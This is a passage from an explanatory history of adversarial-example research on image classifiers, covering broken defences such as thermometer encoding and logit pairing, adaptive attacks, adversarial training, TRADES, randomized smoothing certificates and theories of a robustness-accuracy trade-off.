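Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack needs more steps, but it still succeeds. They used it against thermometer encoding, a defence that Goodfellow helped invent. It turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000) to break the near-linearity that he had blamed in 2014 for adversarial examples. The encoding does not approximate the identity function, so the attackers replaced its sharp steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50% to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255.

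*Stochastic* gradients come from defences that add randomness. One defence for ImageNet randomly resized each picture and padded it with a random border before classifying it. An attacker who computes the gradient for one random draw gets a change to the picture that works for that draw but may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The defenders had considered an attack over a larger set of random patterns and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

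The third case, *vanishing or exploding* gradients, arises when a defence runs a long loop before classifying an image. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model (a network that has learned what natural pictures look like) to move each input back towards a likely picture. Such a loop, when unrolled, is like an extremely deep network, and over so many layers the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. An attacker can sometimes avoid the loop, g, by searching only among pictures that it would leave unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), where g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and searches over z. BPDA alone was enough against PixelDefend, whose accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

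Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences as completely circumvented and one, Defense-GAN, as partially circumvented. Four of the six fell to 0% accuracy, but PixelDefend kept 9% and a detection method kept 5%. Defense-GAN is related to PixelDefend, and its inventors had tested it on handwritten digits, where the attack succeeded only 45% of the time. The attackers did find adversarial examples among the images that its generative model could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The actual defence searched imperfectly for the nearest such image, and this hindered the attack. Later summaries tend to drop the distinction between complete and partial circumvention. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for instance, reports that the attackers circumvented all seven.

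The two remaining papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed in either. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other paper claimed only about 16%, at half the usual perturbation budget. Adding an obfuscating step to adversarial training could make the network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had severely weakened the attack used during training, so the network was never trained on the examples needed to make it robust.

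### Adversarial logit pairing

A month after that paper appeared, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, announced what looked like a breakthrough on ImageNet. Kurakin and Goodfellow had been on the team that in 2016 found adversarial training almost useless there against attacks with many small steps. The new method added a term to adversarial training that rewards the network for giving a picture and its attacked version similar logits (class scores). In outline, the network minimises

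training loss + λ · distance between z(x) and z(x + δ),

where z is the list of logits and λ sets how much the second term counts. The idea is reasonable. Ordinary adversarial training asks only for the right label on both pictures, whereas the extra term asks the network to treat them alike in every class score.

Kannan and colleagues reported that their defence raised accuracy under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%, the best result on ImageNet at the time. They also used their method to attack the leading ImageNet defence, reducing its black-box accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%, which left the two defences tied. The leading defence came from another ICLR 2018 paper, which Athalye and colleagues had left out of their study because it made no white-box claim.

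An accuracy of 27.9% is low for practical purposes, but it was more than eighteen times the earlier figure, on a data set where multi-step attacks had defeated almost every defence. Anyone who believed that adversarial training would scale could have taken the result as confirmation.

Four months later, in July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye re-tested the defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) and found that the claimed robustness did not hold under the threat model for which Kannan and colleagues had claimed it. In October Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues stated the problem in the title of their paper, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). Athalye and colleagues had described this problem in February. Kannan and colleagues had cited that earlier paper, and they were not new to the field. One of them,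 Goodfellow, had publicly doubted that defenders were winning, but he still co-authored two of the defences that were broken in 2018.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

The natural remedy was to require adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and got past all of them. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

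Ten defences lost almost all their accuracy under attack or proved scarcely harder to attack than an undefended model. Three kept a substantial part of their accuracy (last four rows of the table). The figures are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, which was tested at 0.01, about a third of that.

| Defence | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
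|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The defences that kept some accuracy under attack owed little of it to their new techniques. Mixup inference blends each picture with others before classifying it, and its strongest version used an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% by itself. ME-Net deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture. With adversarial training it scored 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone scored over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues did find that ME-Net's underlying classifier had become slightly robust without any adversarial training, which they called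 remarkable, but its accuracy was only about 10%.

Most of the attacks were simple. Breaking ensemble diversity, for example, required no new ideas, only longer and repeated runs of existing attacks. This defence trained several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, so that one change to an image would not fool them all. Its inventors had tested it with only ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy dropped from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three random restarts 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

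Other defences took more thought. One detector added random noise to each input and checked whether the class scores shifted more than they would for an ordinary picture. Standard attacks gave themselves away, because PGD produces unusually confident mistakes and attacks that look for the smallest change stop right at the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead took a genuine picture x* of another class and altered x until its scores matched:

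minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖².

A detector that looks only at scores can hardly distinguish an adversarial input from a genuine picture with the same scores. The detector caught at most 17% of these adversarial inputs, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise.

k-Winners Take All was a deliberate challenge to the 2018 findings. It kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that the output jumps with every tiny change of input, and its inventors said openly that they meant to invalidate the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random points around each picture to recover the overall slope. They then reduced accuracy to 0% for the plain version and to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

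In February 2020, Qin, Frosst and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a way out of the cycle of new defences and new attacks in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*. Their system combined three detection methods, and they argued that an attacker who evaded all three would often produce an image that people would also assign to the attacker's chosen class. Such an image is no longer adversarial, because people and the network agree on its label. They supported this argument with a study in which people labelled the attacked images. Their claim was more interesting than another accuracy figure because it set a target that does not require a defence to withstand every attack.

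This detector was not among the thirteen defences, so the three re-tests neither broke it nor independently confirmed that it works. The failure of other detectors is a reason to doubt it. Several of the thirteen defences rejected suspicious inputs, and some of their inventors had also tested them against attackers who knew about the detector.

### Why peer review missed the failures

All the defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies had passed review at selective conferences, mainly because their inventors had for years tested them against a fixed list of published attacks. Reviewers saw a table in which well-known attacks failed, but a broken defence could produce the same table as a working one. To tell which kind they had, reviewers would have had to design and run a new attack. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack would have been enough to refute a defence. Code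 was often missing too. Complete source code was available for four of the nine defences at the time of the 2018 study, while Tramèr and colleagues could get it for all thirteen of theirs by 2020.

Some warning signs were visible in the defence papers. Athalye and colleagues listed several, such as a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or a random search that finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack does not. Thermometer encoding, for example, had a reported accuracy of 80% under its inventors' white-box attack but 67% against black-box examples transferred from another model. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should never do worse than one without it.

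The clearest case was the defence based on error-correcting codes, whose inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier to guessing, or 10% accuracy on ten classes. The reported accuracy was possible only because the attack used to test the defence was broken. The inventors instead presented the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence of genuine robustness.

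Adaptive testing was supposed to fix this, and the 2020 results show why it only partly did. Researchers often reused an attack that had been adaptive against a different defence. Others built elaborate attacks with several goals that worked against each other. Even careful researchers could miss a successful attack. Asymmetrical adversarial training used one adversarially trained detector per class, and Tramèr and colleagues expected it to withstand their attacks. They wrote that its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". But the loss function in the inventors' own attack raised the scores of all the wrong detectors together, when an attacker needs to fool only one. Defenders also have little to gain from breaking their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues did have something to gain, and they still had to try several ideas on some of the defences.

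They concluded that no automatic tool could replace this work, because someone can always build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack. AutoAttack, then new, had been tested on four of the same thirteen defences and had only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes adaptive evaluation as fast becoming the convention, though it still offered no guarantee.

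Croce and colleagues took a more practical route with RobustBench, a leaderboard restricted to defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. These conditions exclude almost exactly the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The team argues that a standard attack is usually accurate enough for the remaining defences, and adds results from adaptive attacks where someone has run them.

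An attack competition in 2021 gives that view some support. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, allowed only adversarially trained models as targets, partly because these have no randomness and no missing gradients. More than 1,600 teams took part, and the six best attacks caused average error rates between 50.89% and 51.10%. With so many teams attacking the same models and the top results so close, the measured robustness is probably near the true value, at least for attacks that use similar amounts of computation. The organisers capped the computation per image, so a slower attack might have caused more errors.

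### How the attackers chose their targets

People who break defences decide which ones to attack, and an attack that fails makes a less interesting paper. Readers therefore cannot generalise from a count such as "thirteen out of thirteen" to all defences without knowing how the thirteen were chosen.

The 2018 study is the least open to selection bias, because Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR paper on one type of defence and reported the two defences they could not break. They excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. The 2017 study also used a simple selection rule, taking the first seven papers on detection, though early papers on a new idea may be weaker than later ones.

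Tramèr and colleagues used more judgement in choosing defences. They wanted each one to illustrate a different idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They picked some out of suspicion, including k-Winners Take All, whose success would have contradicted what they believed about gradients, and ME-Net, which resembled defences that others had already broken. However, they said that they reported every defence they had initially selected, whatever the results. They also said that they aimed to teach people how to test a defence, and that some of the underlying ideas might still prove useful.

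## Adversarial training, certificates and theories of a limit, 2017 to 2019

Adversarial training held up better than the other defences in the re-tests of 2018 and 2020, and much of the remaining optimism depended on it. Some researchers looked for defences with a mathematical guarantee, not just a good record against known attacks. Others asked whether any method could close the gap, and by 2019 several theorems suggested that this might be impossible.

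### Training against the worst allowed change

Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step attacks in 2016 without success. A year later Mądry and colleagues made it work on smaller pictures. They started by writing down what a robust network should achieve:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ when an attacker changes picture x by δ and the correct label is y. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change in S, the set of changes that the threat model allows. The average is over all the pictures the network might have to label, though in practice developers average over the training set. The outer minimum is the lowest average worst-case loss that any choice of weights can give. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training. Earlier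 adversarial training also fits the formula, with one FGSM step as a rough estimate of the maximum.

Mądry and colleagues wrote that a small worst-case loss would give a "guarantee that no allowed attack will fool the network". But nobody can compute that loss exactly for a large network. PGD finds a damaging change that may not be the worst one, so a small loss under PGD does not rule out another allowed attack that would fool the network.

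The training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD from there. On CIFAR-10 this meant seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take a new batch and attack the updated network afresh.

Step 3 treats δ as fixed, although adjusting the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut by showing that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient computed at the worst δ is also the gradient of the maximum loss. Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

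Mądry and colleagues expected training against PGD to protect a network from other attacks because they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They based this on the peaks in the loss that PGD reached, which lay far apart but were almost equally high. They compared their approach with cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has limited computing power. They assumed instead that the attacker uses only gradients ("first-order" information), as nearly all optimisation in machine learning does. A network that resists PGD would then resist "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches", and attackers without access to the gradients would do worse. The argument rests on experiments, and it does not cover an attacker who searches in some other way.

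The table gives the accuracy of their best networks, with a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest white-box PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures and 3.5% under the strongest PGD attack. After training on FGSM examples, it scored 0.0% under that attack. Compared with ordinary training, multi-step training raised accuracy under the attack by about 42 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight.

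Mądry and colleagues called their MNIST networks "very robust" and their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". They wrote that robust deep learning models "may be within current reach" and that further work in the same direction "will lead to adversarially robust networks" for CIFAR-10. They expected larger networks to help. The CIFAR-10 statement is closer to a forecast than most from the period because it names a data set and uses the word "will", but it gives no date or target accuracy.

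Robustness on MNIST was probably a poor guide to robustness on photographs. The team found that the first layer of the robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer did little more than copy the picture and cut off values below a threshold. Almost every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, and a change of at most 0.3 cannot turn one into the other, so a threshold removes much of the attack. The colour values of a photograph are spread over the whole range, so no threshold separates the content from the attack. Thresholds were not the whole explanation, however. When the researchers built similar filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

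### What held up under other attacks

The CIFAR-10 figure survived. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018, slightly above the figure that Mądry and colleagues had reported themselves.

Adversarially trained models were much less robust to attacks outside the limits used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could change each pixel by slightly more than the training limit of 0.3. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attacks that limit the sum of all the changes instead of the change to each pixel. These attacks can change a few pixels by enough to cross a threshold that would block smaller changes.

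Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted ℓ2 changes, with good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse people. They measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients. A threshold gives a gradient of zero for every pixel below it, and similar obstacles had caused gradient attacks to fail against other defences, so the ℓ2 result deserves less trust than the ℓ∞ one.

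Training against several kinds of change at once is not a simple solution. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites 2019 work by Tramèr and colleagues that found trade-offs between robustness to different types of change, including rotations and shifts of the picture.

### Putting a price on robustness

Adversarial training cost clean accuracy, but its formula gave developers no direct way to choose how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

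robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the network mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between two classes. Robust error is the sum of the two. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so its boundary error was 41.5%, and most of its failures under attack were on pictures that it labeled correctly when they were unaltered.

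Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

The first term of the TRADES training objective rewards the right label on the unaltered picture. The second penalises the network when an attacker can change its answer from the one it gave on the original, whether or not that original answer was correct. The number 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to correctness. Adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers broke in 2018, also compared the two answers. The main difference is that logit pairing trained with an attack on the correct label, while TRADES trains with an attack that tries to move the network's answer as far as possible from its original one.

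Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings of 1/λ, and the table shows four of them. The budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, and the attack was PGD with 20 steps.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robustness rises, each further gain takes away more clean accuracy. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about five more points and raised robust accuracy by six. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% over the whole range of settings.

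A larger network trained with TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. A 1,000-step attack lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy only to 56.4%. TRADES also won a NeurIPS 2018 competition against about 2,000 other submissions. Attackers needed changes 11% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later reported that measurements can overstate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES.

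TRADES was progress, and it also marked a change in attitude. Goodfellow and colleagues had found in 2014 that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits. Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES on the assumption that developers must trade accuracy on unaltered images against robustness.

### Certificates as a way out

A new attack could lower a defence's robust accuracy even if that figure had held up against every earlier attack. Certified defences were supposed to end this "cat-and-mouse game", as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) called it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

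Exact certification methods determine whether any change to an image within a stated radius would alter the prediction, but by 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods are faster but less precise. They either prove that no such change exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the image is safe.

In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues, built conservative proofs of robustness into training. The set of outputs that an attacker can reach by changing a picture has a complicated shape, so they replaced it with a larger, simpler set that they could check completely. If every point in the larger set has the right label, the prediction is safe. Training favours weights for which this proof succeeds.

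The larger set can be much too large. The same thing can happen in related methods that track the range of possible values from layer to layer. Suppose two units in a network both copy the same colour value, which an attacker can set anywhere from 92 to 108, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only each unit's range has to allow for anything from −16 to 16, and the excess grows with every layer.

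Training can make the proof succeed by simplifying the network, but this also makes the network less capable. Cohen and colleagues quote Wong's team as finding that many of the weights in such networks became "identically zero". In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network from Wong's team had an accuracy of 27.1% on clean images and 23.5% under PGD. The gap was small because the network labelled few images correctly even without an attack.

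### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem of proving things about a large network. They used an idea that Lecuyer and colleagues had recently proposed, which they called randomized smoothing. Take any classifier f and build a new classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it changes each colour value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A small adversarial change makes little difference when the noise is much larger.

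Suppose f gives the most common class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and f classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat", then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If f classifies 99% of them as "cat", R rises to 1.16.

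The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the original image, with 90% of it on the "cat" side of a boundary. When an attacker alters the image, the whole cloud moves. The "cat" share falls fastest if the boundary is flat and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that worst case, the cloud's centre starts 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64, and "cat" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone cannot support a guarantee for any larger radius.

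The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so f can be a network of any size. This made smoothing the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-size ImageNet pictures. The defender must train f on noisy pictures, because an ordinary network is trained on few pictures like them and labels them badly.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. They tested 500 pictures and chose the best noise level for each radius.

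| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Random guessing on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so even 12% is a substantial result. Cohen and colleagues wrote that smoothing "reduces the unsolved problem of adversarially robust classification" to ordinary supervised learning, which they considered comparatively solved. If nothing else limited smoothing, better networks would bring better certificates, since developers would only need a classifier that handles random noise well.

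### How small the guarantees are

Larger radii require more noise, which destroys detail that the network needs to classify images. Clean accuracy in the table falls from 67% to 44% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1.

The radii are also small. A change with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, moves each value by only about a third of a step on the 255-step scale. The most common ImageNet test uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which lets an attacker change every value by up to that amount. An attacker who uses the whole budget makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table, so a smoothing certificate of this kind gives no protection against it.

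Gaussian noise gives guarantees only for ℓ2 changes. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give guarantees for other measures of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several attempts to certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

Certified accuracy under the ℓ2 measure has improved considerably. In March 2023 FAR.AI listed the best ImageNet results as 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5, both from a method called DensePure. (It prints the radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, almost certainly by mistake, since work in this area reports radii of 0.5 and upwards.) The result at 0.5 is 29 points higher than Cohen and colleagues achieved in 2019. DensePure labelled 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier,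 while the best undefended model reached 91.0%. FAR.AI calls this loss a "robustness tax". The loss is far larger on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget, where the small certified network on RobustBench mislabels more than half of the unaltered pictures.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

All these methods gave up some clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss could be unavoidable, rather than a fixable fault in the methods. Mądry, who had written about a year earlier that secure networks were within reach, was a coauthor.

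"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes a simple task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on the label times a small number η. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging many of them cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

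An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move all the weak features from the right side to the wrong one. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is 1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ (where δ now means the error rate) has a robust accuracy of at most

(p / (1 − p)) · δ,

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

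The 19% figure follows from how an accurate classifier must treat inputs whose features conflict. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier with an overall error of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of those inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. If an attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right, the features conflict in the same way and the classifier cannot tell the two cases apart. It still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, but they are now wrong. At most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs, are still classified correctly. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task itself.

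The result depends on assuming that no feature is both reliable enough for 99% accuracy and hard to manipulate. One objection is that real photographs must contain such features, because people recognise cats accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They added that a network might use such patterns even if it could classify accurately without them.

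In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, largely the same group, gave another reason not to read the theorem as a law. They described a similar artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Robust training finds this classifier, whereas ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) addressed the practical side by adding images without human labels to methods such as TRADES and using an ordinary network to label them.

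Experiments showed a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. This may explain why the early MNIST results had seemed to show no trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. Its fitted curve implies that raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the ℓ∞ change an attacker needs. One suggested reason is that a model has to be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar dog breeds apart. These results do not prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, but they counted against the idea that robustness would arrive as a side effect of better accuracy.

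### High dimensions and hard computation

Other theorists looked for geometric limits on robustness. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a team led by Justin Gilmer trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The networks made no mistakes on millions of random test points, but the researchers could find misclassified points close to typical correctly classified ones. They proved that on a sphere with many dimensions, even a tiny error rate means that most points are close to a misclassified one.

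A calculation for a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, shows how strong the effect is. Along any direction, almost every point on the sphere lies near the middle, with a standard deviation of only 1/√3072, or about 0.018. If a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the sphere, its errors are furthest from other points when they form a single cap. The edge of that cap is 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.056, from the middle, so even in this case a typical point is only 0.056 from an error. Cutting the error rate a millionfold, to one in a billion, less than doubles that distance, to 0.108.

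The proof assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly. Photographs occupy a small, highly structured part of the space of possible pictures, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Adversarial training also suggests that this limit was not what made real networks fragile. The robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered pictures, compared with 4.8% for its normally trained counterpart, yet it was much harder to fool.

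*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, a 2018 paper by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, treated images as points in a high-dimensional cube. It proved that every classifier has some class whose images are mostly either mislabelled already or close to an image with a different label, provided the images of that class are not too crowded together. Real photographs of cats are extremely crowded compared with all the images a grid of pixels could show, and the theorem guarantees nothing when the crowding is strong enough. Whether adversarial examples are inevitable therefore depends on the data, the size of the allowed change and how that change is measured.

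In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2018), Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn attributed the limit to computation. They constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it. A simple linear method quickly learns an accurate classifier for the task, but no efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns from statistical averages over the data can find the robust one. This undermines the hope that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from the universal approximation theorem in 2014, because a network may be able to represent a robust solution that no practical training method can find. The result is limited because the team designed the task to be hard. Nobody has shown that recognising cats is hard in the same way, and human vision suggests that it is not.

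Ilyas and colleagues noted that theories of this kind often do not fully explain what researchers observe in real networks. None of the theories proves that a gap must remain on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. But they made it reasonable to doubt that an achievable solution had to exist, an assumption few people had questioned in 2014.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues made the most influential argument of 2019. Drawing on experiments with ordinary image collections, they proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks learn patterns that are real and useful but easy to reverse.

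They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

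A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust.

In one experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They recorded how the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network responded to a training picture, then adjusted a randomly chosen, unrelated picture until the layer responded in the same way. The new picture contained the features that the robust network used, while anything else in it came from the unrelated picture and had no connection with the label. They trained a fresh network on these pictures by ordinary means. It did well on the original test set and was considerably robust, although its training set contained no attacked pictures. When they repeated the procedure with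 an ordinary network as the source, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as on the training method. Because the procedure requires a robust network to begin with, it is not a shortcut to robust classifiers.

In their other experiment, they took a picture of, say, a dog, changed it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to a person. They chose each new label at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, for example that all dogs become cats. They then trained new networks on the mislabelled pictures and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels.

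| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the version with the fixed rule, the new network got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images right, where guessing would score 10%. A network that learned from the visible shapes would have called every dog a cat and done worse than guessing. The new network could only have learned from the tiny changes, so they must carry information about what real cats look like, in a form that people cannot see.

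This also offered an explanation for transfer, which Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013. If the brittle patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that the designs that learned most from them were the most vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

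Critics found limits to the result. Gabriel Goh showed that in the version with random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that had leaked into the altered pictures. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use any useful pattern, and networks trained on them learned nothing of value. Some adversarial examples may therefore be plain mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples could have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes one in the network instead of the data, namely that networks store more features than they can keep separate, so the features interfere with one another.

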